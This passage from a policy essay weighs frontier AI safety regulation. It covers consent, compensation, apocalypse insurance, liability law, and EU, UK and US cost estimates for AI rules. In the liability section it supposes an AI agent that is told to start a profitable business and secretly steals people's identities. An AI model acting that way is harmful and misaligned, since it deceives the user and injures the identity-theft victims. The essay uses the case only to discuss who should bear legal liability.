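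The baseline can also change the total. An analyst who asks what people would pay for safety assumes that they don't already have a right to it. Coplan, in *The Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis*, points out that one could equally ask how much a polluter would have to pay to buy out every neighbour. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If each of the 49 million others in the example would pay $200 for the extra safety but demand at least $300 to give it up, using the second figure raises the rule's net gain from $8 billion to $12.9 billion.

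Coplan thinks the common law favors people harmed by pollution. In 1913, New York's highest court upheld an order closing a $1 million paper mill to protect a farmer downstream, and it refused to weigh the mill's costs against the farmer's small loss. Courts later relaxed this protection to accommodate industry. In Coplan's view, a pollution rule therefore restores an old entitlement and takes nothing from factory owners that was rightfully theirs.

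This is a good answer to anyone who claims that property rights include a right to pollute. It helps less with frontier AI, because the mill was already damaging a particular farm, while a model that might cause a disaster has not yet damaged anything.

Neither baseline works if taken literally. A right never to be endangered would forbid driving, and a right to do anything until someone gets hurt would let a person store explosives in an apartment building. Both sides need a threshold of acceptable risk, and must then decide whether releasing an untested frontier model is more like driving or storing explosives. That depends largely on how dangerous the model is, and we can't learn that from a theory of entitlements.

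### The patient whose treatment is late

Suppose a patient dies of cancer because a safety rule delayed a cure by two years. The patient's family could compare the state to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. A supporter of the rule could compare the state to a scientist who retires a year before she would have found the cure, or to an agency that refuses to fund the research. We would not normally say that the scientist or the agency harmed the patient.

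The gunman is the closer comparison in one respect, because the state forbids other people to help rather than merely declining to help. But the surgeon's operation endangers nobody else. Suppose the surgeon's equipment had a 1 in 10 chance of exploding and killing everyone in the next ward. A guard who stopped the operation would still leave the patient to die, but the patient had no right to a rescue that put those people at risk without their consent.

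This defence covers only the delay that safety requires. If a regulator takes three months to read a test report that needs two weeks, patients have a much stronger complaint about the extra time.

The distinction doesn't affect the cost-benefit total, but it matters to people who think it is worse for a government to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Money costs aside, even they could accept the illustrative rule unless they thought causing a death was at least ten times as bad.

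### What different kinds of consent could show

Unanimous consent would remove the need to settle the baseline. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) notes that consent is the difference between borrowing and stealing. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) compare what five political philosophers say about explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent.

Explicit consent is an actual agreement. A company that signs a contract to test an unreleased model explicitly consents to the risks, at least those it knows about. This is the strongest kind of consent, but very few of the people a catastrophe could kill have given it. A farmer in another country has made no such agreement, and even the developer may not understand the risk well enough to explain it to him.

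Tacit consent is agreement inferred from what people do. John Locke thought that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a government, such as its roads, tacitly accepts its laws but may leave. Chung and Schiff object that leaving has to be a realistic option, and that it isn't when people need AI systems to file taxes or claim welfare. Tacit consent is even harder to infer for the risk of a global catastrophe, which nobody could escape by leaving. The owners of AI developers can leave much more easily. Someone who buys shares after a law requires audits knows about the audits and can sell the shares, so tacit consent is a better argument for imposing the burden on owners than for imposing the risk on bystanders. The argument doesn't work for the seriously ill, who cannot choose to stop needing treatment.

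Hypothetical consent is what reasonable people would agree to under fair conditions, such as Rawls's, in which they don't know their own place in society. A person with an equal chance of being anyone in the illustrative country would gain $80 on average from the rule and might accept it. Someone who cared mainly about avoiding the worst position might refuse because of the 1 percent chance of being seriously ill.

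Hypothetical consent can include foreigners and people not yet born, although Chung and Schiff note that Rawls's own theory is mostly about single states. But Nozick denied that hypothetical consent gives anyone permission to act. Even if I would have sold you my car for $20,000, you may not take it while I sleep and leave the money on the table. Hypothetical consent is evidence that a rule is reasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone has agreed to the rule.

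In a democracy, citizens consent to laws by taking part in making them, which Rousseau thought legitimate authority required. A legislature that considers a safety rule and rejects it has arguably accepted the risk for its own citizens. But when legislators in California and New York dropped outside evaluation from their AI bills, they could not accept the remaining risk for people in Portugal. Similarly, a legislature that delays a medicine cannot accept that delay for patients abroad.

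Chung and Schiff recommend combining local participation and national accountability with international ethics councils. Where people can't realistically opt out, they suggest safeguards such as a period for citizens to review and challenge major changes before they take effect. They are mainly concerned with AI systems that governments use to make decisions about people, but the idea could apply to frontier models too. The councils would then give people abroad a voice, but no veto unless the councils could stop a release.

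Anyone who insists on actual consent therefore has a problem with both the release and the delay.

### Nozick on compensation

Perhaps whoever imposes a risk without consent could compensate the people exposed to it. Nozick discussed this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he defined full compensation as a payment that leaves a person no worse off than if the act had not happened.

Nozick didn't think that being willing to pay full compensation makes every act permissible. If people could injure anyone they liked as long as they paid, everyone would live in fear, and those who were never injured would get no compensation for that fear. Full compensation also lets the person who acts keep the whole gain, which they might have had to share if they had needed consent first.

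But Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety may owe compensation to the person they stop. If they forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, for example, they should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by helping with taxi fares. He limited this to ordinary activities that people cannot give up without serious disadvantage, so they would owe nothing to someone they forbid to play Russian roulette on others.

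On this view, the owners in the illustrative example have a weak claim, since a net loss of $400 hardly puts someone earning $200,000 at a serious disadvantage. The seriously ill have a stronger claim because the rule keeps them from buying treatments they would otherwise have had, even though it does not directly forbid them to do anything. The 89 million people who gain from the rule could cover the $1.8 billion loss to the ill by paying about $20 each.

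Money is of little use to a patient who dies, so the best compensation might be better care. If hospitals could prevent deaths among the ill for $5 million each, $1 billion would prevent 200 a year and offset the effect of the delay. The ill would then be safer with the rule than without it. A critic could reply that such care would be worth paying for even without the rule, so it counts as a benefit of the rule only if the government would not otherwise have provided it.

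### Buying everyone's permission in advance

A proposal known as apocalypse insurance extends compensation to the risk of human extinction. Ordinary liability insurance pays out after an accident, so it can't compensate anyone if the accident kills everyone. Developers would instead pay each person in advance for permission to put their life at risk, and the payments would rise with the danger. Developers could borrow against future profits, and any that still couldn't pay would have to stop.

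In the illustrative example, having no rule adds 2 in 100,000 to each person's yearly risk of death. The table's figures are based on the assumption that everyone would accept a payment equal to the value of that added risk. They are also based on the generous assumption that developers could collect the value of everything saved by having no rule, including the 200 lives saved among the ill.

| | VSL of $10 million | VSL of $5 million |
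| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment to each person | $200 | $100 |
| Cost of everyone's consent | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Amount saved by having no rule | $12 billion | $11 billion |
| Left over after paying | −$8 billion | +$1 billion |

The developers can afford to buy consent at the lower value, but at the higher value they can't and have to accept the rule. The last row is the cost-benefit result for the rule with the sign reversed, because both calculations put the same price on risk. But when developers buy consent, people actually receive the money and can refuse it.

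Refusals would change the result. If 1 person in 100 would not accept the risk at any price, a million people would have a veto. A developer might be able to keep these people away from some everyday accidents, but not from a disaster that killed everyone. Other people might accept the risk but hold out for more money. Coplan cites the legal scholar Richard Posner on a railway whose sparks threatened the farms along its line. A single farmer who refused to sell could have stopped the trains.

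Requiring unanimous agreement would therefore block almost any technology that puts many people at risk. A government could instead set a price and let the developer go ahead by paying it, but the people who had refused would then be paid without having consented.

Compensation would soon become unaffordable for risks that were larger or fell on more people. At a VSL of $10 million, permission to impose a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the illustrative country would cost $10 trillion, more than the country's yearly income. If the original risk also fell on 8 billion people abroad, paying them $200 each would cost $1.6 trillion. If payments were instead proportional to income, a person earning $5,000 would receive only about $14, so endangering poor people would cost the least. The scheme also could not compensate future people.

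Apocalypse insurance draws on libertarian principles, but libertarians disagree about it. *Risk and the Libertarian Case for Redistribution* (2018) argues that libertarians should think it wrong to impose a non-negligible risk of harm on people without their consent, and that obtaining consent will require payments. But Murray Rothbard held that a threat counts as aggression only if it is "palpable, immediate, and direct". He feared that governments could use vague future threats to excuse any tyranny. The libertarian Walter Block has argued on similar grounds that flying a plane over someone's house doesn't violate their rights.

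Rothbard's fear is reasonable. A right to payment for every unwelcome effect would be absurd, because people could charge each other for offensive opinions. But his test seems to allow a developer to run a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, as long as the danger is some years away. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has criticised libertarians' ban on aggression for treating risk as all or nothing. A sensible ban would need a threshold that depends on how likely and how serious the harm is.

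### Paying everyone at risk or only the victims

Apocalypse insurance pays everyone put at risk. Ferretti notes in *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation* that the usual alternative is to pay only those whom the risk harms.

Endörfer thinks the choice between paying people in advance for a risk and compensating victims afterwards exposes a weakness in ex ante contractualism. In his air travel example, Jeb, an Amish farmer, had a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by falling debris and loses an arm to it. A payment of $500,000 would make up for the loss. The airline could promise that sum to every victim, or it could give everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance and nothing more to victims. Each scheme is worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer the promise. If the advance payment rises to $1, an ex ante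 contractualist should prefer it to the promise. Yet it seems callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he was owed only the dollar.

One reply is that cautious people would prefer the promise. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment would change their minds. A second reply is that we have a general duty to help injured people. But if that duty only gets Jeb to a hospital, he is still much worse off than he could easily have been. If it also replaces his lost income, the ex post view can allow air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

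A better reply may be that Jeb could have spent the money on insurance. At a fair price, 50 cents would buy him $500,000 of cover. If he knew about the risk and an insurer offered him that policy, it seems less callous to leave the choice to him. If no insurer offered it, the dollar was a poor substitute for the promise.

The ex post view has more trouble with death, because Endörfer accepts that no payment can compensate for it. The view therefore forbids an activity that will foreseeably kill someone, unless the activity saves more people than it kills, as when speeding ambulances kill one person but save two. An early release that saved 200 patients and killed 2,000 other people would not meet this exception.

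Other contractualists disagree about how much contractualism can explain about compensation. David Alm, in *Contractualism, Reciprocity, Compensation* (2008), argues that it can't explain why compensation should be proportionate to the harm. Yunmeng Cai, in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, uses contractualism to defend a duty to compensate victims, shared by everyone who benefits from the risk. Cai sees this as a case for social insurance. On Cai's view, both the owners and the customers in the illustrative example would contribute to compensation if the government adopted no rule.

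### Paying people when the government rejects a rule

Coplan is concerned with people who lose protection because a rule fails a cost-benefit test. In one of his examples, a power plant would earn $1 million a year in profit and cause $1.5 million worth of illness. Equipment costing $2 million would eliminate the pollution, while equipment costing $500,000 would leave $300,000 worth of illness. A cost-benefit analyst chooses the cheaper equipment. The investor keeps a $500,000 profit, but $300,000 of it comes at the neighbours' expense.

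Coplan would make the plant compensate the neighbours. The investor would then see the plant's true return of $200,000 and might build a solar farm instead. If there is no workable way to compensate the neighbours, he thinks a regulator should be free to impose the stricter standard even though it fails the cost-benefit test.

The version of the illustrative rule that cuts everyone's risk by only 1 in 100,000 fails the test by $2 billion. Rejecting it saves the owners and customers $10 billion, but each of the 49 million others loses safety worth $100. Under Coplan's principle, the government should either arrange for those people to receive a total of $4.9 billion or be willing to adopt the rule anyway.

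Coplan's argument is a serious challenge to using the Kaldor-Hicks test against a safety rule, but it has no obvious limit. He says that a cost of $2 to a business can never justify failing to prevent $1 of harm to someone who gets no compensation, and the same reasoning would apply if the cost were $2,000. He also says little about people who have polluted nothing but lose when a strict rule goes ahead, such as the seriously ill. Their losses are uncompensated too, so by his reasoning they should count against adopting the rule.

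### Liability and insurance

Courts can also make whoever causes harm pay for it. In 1970, New York's highest court let a cement plant keep operating despite the dust it spread over neighbouring land, provided its owners paid the neighbours permanent damages. A developer that expected to pay for the damage its models caused would have a reason to make them safer, even without a mandatory rule.

Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, argues that liability has a major advantage when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Legislators have to settle that question before they can write a sensible rule, but under liability, developers pay according to the harm that occurs. If frontier models turn out to be safe, developers pay little, whereas the illustrative rule would cost $12 billion a year whether or not the models are safe.

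Under negligence law, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Weil expects courts applying negligence law to ask whether the developer followed standard safety practices, not whether it should have built the model at all. Similarly, a court asks whether a driver who hit someone was drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk.

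Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would fill one gap in current law. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The user may be blameless, and the victims may be unable to identify any precaution the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a legal wrong and neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

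Strict liability can also discourage useful releases, because developers would pay for the harm but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose the illustrative example assumed 1,100 accident deaths without a rule, instead of 2,000. Early release would then bring $12 billion in benefits and $11 billion in harm. But $2 billion of the benefit is the survival of the ill, which developers could not collect, so they would weigh at most $10 billion against $11 billion in liability and hold the models back. Weil thinks concerns about innovation are overstated because AI's promise would still give developers strong reasons to invest. That is plausible for AI as a whole but less so for medical uses that bring in little revenue.

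Proof is a bigger obstacle. Suppose frontier models raise the yearly number of deaths of some kind from 10,000 to 12,000, and nobody can tell which deaths they caused. The chance that a model caused any particular death is 1 in 6. Courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Under that rule, no family could win, and developers would pay for none of the 2,000 deaths. A court could instead award every family a sixth of its loss. Developers would then pay the right total, but most of the money would go to families they had not harmed. In 1980, California's Supreme Court allowed something similar for a drug sold by many manufacturers. Coplan favours this approach for pollution but notes that other courts have been reluctant to extend it.

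A company also can't pay more in damages than it has. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, the policy writer Dean Ball imagines a cyberattack with one of Anthropic's models that does $5 trillion in damage, when the company is worth only $800 billion. Victims would recover at most 16 cents on the dollar. If the attack had a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected damage would be $50 billion, but the owners' expected loss would be no more than $8 billion. They would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion to prevent it, even though that would be worthwhile for society.

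Compulsory insurance could help with medium-sized harms. If each of 100 developers had an independent 1 percent yearly chance of causing $10 billion in damage, yearly premiums of about $100 million each would cover the average loss. Insurers would also have a reason to charge careless developers more. But a $5 trillion loss would probably bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer. If the government promised to cover the rest, taxpayers would have to pay for damage that developers had done to them.

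These gaps are much larger for catastrophes than for everyday harms. A well-designed liability law might make some safety rules unnecessary, but it can't replace a rule against risks whose damages developers could never pay.

### The case for state authority and the case for restraint

Ball calls himself a classical liberal and opposes nearly all AI regulation, including bans and pauses. But he supports a state role in managing catastrophic risks from people misusing AI, for four reasons. Catastrophes are very bad, national defence is one of the state's main purposes, and companies have little incentive to prevent damage greater than their own value. He also argues that national security agencies will want to control models once they are powerful enough to be weapons, so it is better to define the state's role narrowly in advance than to let those agencies take over.

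The argument from incentives is the strongest, because it rests on a problem that markets and courts can't fix. It is slightly overstated, since owners who stand to lose $800 billion still have a good reason to be careful. The practical argument shows only that the state probably will intervene, not that it is entitled to. Ball's greatest fear is that the state will monopolise advanced AI, which could make government far more oppressive and deprive people of the technology's benefits. The American export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggest that this fear has some basis.

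Friedman (2026), in *Freedom First*, accepts that AI does real harm but argues that people who want to restrict it should have to show that a restriction is necessary, narrow and unlikely to concentrate power. He would rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and defamation, and he opposes any requirement that developers get official approval before release. He also warns that American courts may treat some AI rules as restrictions on speech.

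His main practical worry is regulatory capture, in which the largest companies help write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 1 percent of revenue from a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but 0.05 percent from one with $10 billion. New York's revenue threshold protects small companies from the state's heavier duties, but it doesn't prevent the largest from influencing the rules.

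Friedman's reliance on existing law works best when victims can identify the company that harmed them and that company can pay. It works poorly for a catastrophe, for the reasons Ball gives. Where Friedman places the burden of proof also depends on what he assumes people are entitled to. If they are entitled not to be endangered, the developer should have to show that its model is safe enough, just as an airline has to show that its planes are fit to fly.

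But someone who rejects Friedman's baseline can still accept much of his caution, because an official who blocks a safe model also imposes a serious loss on people who never agreed to it. The objection to prior approval applies directly to the illustrative rule, which holds back releases. It is much weaker against a duty to report incidents or publish a safety framework, because the developer still decides whether to release.

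Ball would put private institutions between the state and the developers, partly to stop the state from controlling the models. This could limit both dangers, but only if the institutions were independent of the companies they oversaw. An auditor that depends on a few large developers for its fees has a reason to be lenient, which is presumably why Illinois's audit requirements address conflicts of interest.

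## How governments have assessed AI rules

A legislature can pass a frontier AI law without comparing its costs and benefits. In the United States, the duty to make that comparison comes mainly from presidential orders, which bind federal agencies but not Congress. State legislatures usually have no such duty either, though they may ask for a fiscal estimate, a forecast of a bill's effect on the government's own budget. A fiscal estimate for New York's RAISE Act would include the salaries of the state's regulators, but not a developer's lost sales or the value of a catastrophe avoided. Because large developers help pay for the regulator, the estimated cost to the state could be small even if the law were very expensive for them.

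US federal agencies have to analyse rules with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. The European Commission and British departments prepare impact assessments for their major proposals. But the European Parliament and the member states can rewrite a proposal after the Commission has assessed it, as they did with the AI Act.

### How an assessment could stop a federal AI rule

If Congress told an agency to regulate frontier models, the agency would draft a rule, analyse its costs and benefits, and send the draft and the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews regulations for the White House. The public would then comment, and opponents could challenge the final rule in court. An unfavourable analysis could hurt the rule inside the agency, at OIRA or in court, but such analyses have rarely been decisive at any of these stages.

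Agencies often write the analysis after they have settled on the rule. Many analyses are a few pages of discussion without figures, which gives OIRA little to object to. Agencies have withdrawn about 6 percent of rules during OIRA's review, often for political reasons. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that when an analysis conflicted with what the president wanted, the president's preference almost always won.

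About 30 percent of the rules that opponents challenge in court fail, but most challenges concern law or procedure. A judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious", so in practice the agency must give a reason for each important choice in its analysis. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran OIRA, has speculated that a rule costing $600 million to prevent a financial crisis would survive a court challenge without any figure for its benefits. A rule to prevent AI catastrophes would need the same tolerance from the courts.

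In June 2024, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If an agency based a frontier AI rule on an old law, it would now probably be more likely to lose in court over its authority than over its cost-benefit analysis. A February 2025 executive order also gave the White House more influence by extending OIRA's review to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission.

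### What the European Commission counted in the AI Act

The European Commission published its assessment of the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks such assessments in draft, and the board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence* records a positive opinion on the second attempt. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models after the proposal, so the Commission's figures concern "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing between job applicants, and not frontier models as such.

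The Commission compared five options, from a voluntary label to compulsory requirements for all AI. It preferred compulsory requirements for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It estimated the cost of the requirements for an average AI system, assumed to cost €170,000 to develop, by multiplying the working time each requirement would take by an hourly wage.

| Requirement | Cost per system | Included in the main estimate? |
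| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, because companies should do this anyway |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because the user pays for it |

The included items cost about €10,800. The Commission assumed that companies would do a third of this work without a law, which left €6,000 to €7,000, or roughly 4 to 5 percent of the cost of the system. It then took a high forecast of €65 billion for AI investment in 2025 and assumed that 5 to 15 percent of systems would be high-risk. This gave a compliance cost of €100 million to €500 million, plus about €100 million for verification. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) uses the same range for compliance.

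The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that the Act would add 17 percent to all AI spending and cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. The 17 percent is the sum of all five items in the table. CEPS (2021), whose researchers worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, replied that the think tank had treated an upper limit as the cost for every AI system and ignored what companies already do. The first objection is convincing because most systems would not be high-risk. If only 5 to 15 percent of systems bore the cost, €30 billion would become €1.5 billion to €4.5 billion over five years.

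The Commission's own total may still be too low. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) points out that the Commission left out some categories of cost that its supporting study had counted. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), the think tank's analyst Ben Mueller included the cost of quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to check its products, which can be hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff called this misleading because most companies making AI already have such a system. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices but less so for a start-up.

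The Commission made no comparable calculation of the safety benefits. It described the lower risk of death, injury and damage in words, and scored how well each option would meet its objectives on a scale from "0" to "+++". It did cite an analysis suggesting that a common European framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. But those gains come from having one set of rules instead of many, and they don't measure how much harm the rules would prevent.

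In some places the Commission did not weigh costs against benefits. It considered recruitment software that would be profitable only if the seller didn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. In such cases, it wrote, respect for the right not to suffer discrimination would prevail over the lost business. A supporter of cost-benefit analysis would ask how large the loss was, which may not matter to someone who thinks people have that right.

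The Commission distinguished groups of companies much more carefully than groups of people. A compliance cost of €7,000 is about 4 percent of the value an average small or medium-sized company adds each year, and about 0.01 percent for an average large one. The Commission mostly treated citizens as a single group, although it expected disadvantaged people to gain from less discrimination. It also considered it irrelevant whether the law put a duty on developers or users, since developers would eventually pass on any cost. This is a strong assumption about who ultimately bears the cost, which affects how many people a rule leaves worse off.

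### Savings from a delay, and a British attempt

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a law, known as the Omnibus, to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. The law took effect in July 2026. The Commission published a staff document with the proposal instead of a full impact assessment. That document, *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), puts the savings from the AI changes, as first proposed, at €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year.

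At least half of that comes from replacing companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Legislators had added this duty, so the 2021 assessment did not cover its cost. The Commission assumed that it cost an average of up to €1,000 per company for 222,750 companies, or €222.75 million in total. It based this estimate on a survey and its own judgement about what companies would spend anyway. If the true average were €200, the savings would be about €178 million lower.

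Another €68 million to €204 million in savings comes from delaying the high-risk duties until technical standards are ready. The Commission used a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary AI pact to estimate that complying without standards would cost 34 percent more. But about 40 percent of the companies gave no figure, and the 34 percent results from counting them as expecting no increase. The companies that did answer gave an average of about 57 percent. That would put the saving at €113 million to €340 million, so the Commission probably understated it.

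The delay also postpones protection for the people the high-risk duties were meant to help. The Commission acknowledged this effect on fundamental rights, but called the delay proportionate because applying the rules without standards could be unworkable or extremely costly. This may be right, but the lost protection can't be weighed against the savings because the Commission put no figure on it. It did quantify savings as small as the €148,500 a year that companies would save by not registering certain systems. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the savings estimates as simplistic and one-sided, and warns that legal uncertainty and new loopholes could outweigh the savings.

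Britain's digital ministry commissioned Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) before deciding whether to regulate. The study compares no new AI regulation with two hypothetical alternatives, a central AI regulator and changes to the rules for particular sectors. The consultancy modelled how bans, compliance costs, consumer trust and uncertainty would affect the value of the AI market. It also counted the cost of the regulators and the compliance costs of other firms that build AI for their own use.

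Bans reduced the market's value by much more than any other measure. However, Frontier Economics said the harm a ban would prevent could not yet be quantified, even though it considered bans the main tool for preventing harm. It discussed harms such as discrimination and social manipulation separately, and urged readers not to look only at the numbers. Market value is a poor measure of whether a ban is worthwhile. For example, banning a product that defrauds its users would lower the market's value by whatever they had been paying.

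The consultancy thought its estimates of the economic losses might also be too low, because they left out lower productivity in businesses that use AI and any research and development that regulation would discourage.

### Costs in hours of work

American estimates of AI compliance costs also start from the working time that compliance requires. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) examines California's assessment of draft privacy rules that would apply to up to 52,326 businesses. One set required businesses to assess the risks of how they process personal data. Another required them to tell people about automated decisions on matters such as loans and jobs, and to let people opt out. California narrowed the rules before finalizing them.

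The state's economists estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 per business at $56.40 an hour. They did not know how many businesses the rule would cover, so they averaged the totals for a quarter, half and all of the businesses it might cover, which gave $207 million. For automated decisions, they estimated $835 million, assuming 240 to 360 hours of programming. Cybersecurity audits and other changes brought the estimated first-year cost to about $3.4 billion.

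Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, discusses only the costs of these rules. He objects to the averaging and thinks an estimate for a rule meant for every business should assume that every business complies. He also notes that small companies may have to hire consultants. At a market rate of $148 an hour, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760.

These are reasonable criticisms, but Rinehart's ten-year totals appear to contain a large error. He estimates that the risk assessments would cost $4 billion to $7 billion and the rules on automated decisions $18 billion to $28 billion. Yet the risk assessments would cost $207 million in the first year and no more than $62 million in each of the next nine, which adds up to less than $0.8 billion. His figures match a calculation that counts the full ten-year cost in each of the ten years. At his discount rate of 2 percent, the totals should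 be about $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion for risk assessments and $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion for automated decisions.

Rinehart then asked three language models to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed to comply with California's rules and with a federal proposal on frontier AI. The table shows their estimates for the first year.

| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
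| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal frontier AI reports | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

He concludes that the models' cost estimates were consistently much higher than the officials'. This is true for later years under the California rules, but not for the first year. ChatGPT's estimate for the federal rule was below the official figure, as was most of its range for automated decisions. Claude's estimate for the federal rule was four times ChatGPT's.

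Rinehart calls all these estimates heroic and offers the models' answers only as a check on intuition. The next step would be to compare those answers with the hours that companies record, since two models could give similar answers only because they were trained on similar texts.

The federal proposal is the closest of these to the laws on frontier models. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed that developers of the most advanced models and owners of the largest computing clusters report to it every quarter. It estimated that up to 15 companies would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on reporting. Trade groups said the estimate was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company.

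Officials have a poor record of estimating paperwork. Rinehart cites a Government Accountability Office review that found one estimate as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high. But the dispute hardly matters for a reporting duty of this kind, because even at $815,500 for each of 15 companies, the total is about $12 million a year. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, the duty would be worth having if it prevented an average of two deaths a year.

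### The American regulatory budget

The deregulation order of January 2025 requires a federal agency to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal whenever it proposes a new one. It also limits the total cost that each agency's new rules may add in a year. Savings from repeals can offset these costs, but the benefits of a new rule cannot.

The illustrative rule would use up $10 billion of this budget whether it prevented 2,000 deaths or none. The agency could make room for it by repealing ten older safety rules that together cost $10 billion a year. This exchange would save a net 1,300 lives if the older rules had prevented 500 deaths a year, but would lead to a net 700 more deaths if they had prevented 2,500, and the effect on the budget would be the same in both cases.

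The usual argument for a regulatory budget is that Congress limits what an agency spends but not what its rules require others to spend. Each new rule may look affordable, while the total keeps growing and nobody has a reason to remove old rules that no longer work. This is a serious argument, and it applies to AI too, since a developer may have to comply with several states' laws as well as the European Union's. But while it supports reviewing old rules, it doesn't justify leaving the benefits of new ones out of the analysis.

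Clyde Wayne Crews, who supports the ten-for-one policy, tracks its results in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026). Among the largest rules that agencies had recently completed by July 2026, 25 were deregulatory and 12 were regulatory, or about two to one. Another 27 were not counted, mostly because they concerned spending programmes or were exempt. The policy would require 120 repeals to offset the 12 new rules. Crews says that smaller repeals and withdrawn guidance may make up the difference, but that the administration has yet to show that they do. He also wants Congress to put the reforms into law and require complete reports.

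The number of rules is a poor measure of their effects. One of the 12 additions requires reminders for rear seat belts, and the 25 removals include the repeal of limits on hazardous air pollution from power plants. Crews thinks the repeals may have a much larger economic effect than the new rules. That could be true of both the costs and the protection they remove.

Shapiro criticised the two-for-one order of Trump's first term for ignoring benefits. He says it discarded a framework that presidents of both parties had kept for 36 years. The same objection applies to the ten-for-one order. More recently, Shapiro criticised an OIRA memo of October 2025 that cuts the time for reviewing most deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28 and lets agencies leave some benefits of deregulation unquantified, such as greater private freedom. He believes the memo amounts to an instruction to OIRA to ignore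 evidence that a repeal does more harm than good. He expects a future president who favours regulation will see little reason to require careful analysis either.

The shorter deadline is the more worrying change, because OIRA would have almost no time to find mistakes. Unquantified benefits are harder to object to in principle, since a frontier AI rule would probably depend on them too. An official who accepts an unquantified reduction in catastrophes as a benefit has to explain why an increase in freedom must be quantified.

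A federal AI rule might be exempt from the budget. The order exempts rules issued for national security purposes, and Crews's list of exempt rules includes several on border security. A duty to report dangerous capabilities to a security agency might qualify for the exemption, while a consumer protection rule with similar requirements probably would not.

### Why some effects have no figure

The costs of complying with a safety rule are easier to estimate than its benefits, because wages and equipment have market prices and most of what the rule protects does not. Silverman (2025), in *The Biden Administration’s Initiative to Modernize Regulatory Review*, reports the complaint that cost-benefit analysis therefore favours industry. He would have democratic institutions decide how much safety is worth, and leave economists to find the cheapest way to achieve it. For frontier AI, the second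 task would also be difficult. Nobody knows how much an audit or a month of testing reduces the risk of a catastrophe, so an economist could not easily tell which would achieve the same reduction for less money.

Shapiro's history suggests that the bias is not permanent. As economists got better at measuring the health and environmental benefits of regulation, cost-benefit analysis began to support stricter rules, and opponents of regulation lost interest in it. But those economists could study people who had breathed polluted air, and there is no similar record of AI catastrophes to study.

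Some costs are also missing. An estimate based on working hours includes the time that staff spend on tests and reports, but almost nothing for a three-month wait before release, since waiting takes no work. The delay could be the largest cost of a rule like the illustrative one. The Commission discussed effects on innovation and health qualitatively, and expected greater trust to lead people to use AI more. The table shows roughly what result each method would give for the illustrative rule.

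| Method | Costs reported | Safety benefits reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working hours, as in California's estimates | Staff time only | Not part of the calculation |
| The Commission's AI Act assessment | Compliance and verification; delay in words | Words and plus signs |
| Frontier Economics' model | Compliance, regulators and a smaller AI market | Words |
| The US regulatory budget | At least $10 billion | None |
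| The cost-benefit analysis used in the illustrative example | $12 billion, including 200 deaths | $20 billion |

Neither the Commission nor Frontier Economics estimated how much any group's risk of death or injury would change. The Commission's method could show that €7,000 is about a tenth of the value an average company with fewer than ten employees adds in a year, but not that the illustrative rule makes the seriously ill less safe and everyone else safer.

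## What an assessment must show to justify a mandatory rule

A government can choose safety rules by standards other than net benefit. American statutes already contain two stricter standards, and many people who worry about AI would prefer precaution or a fixed limit on acceptable risk. Each of these alternatives would settle some of the disagreements about the illustrative rule, but only by leaving out something important.

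### Safe and feasible levels of risk

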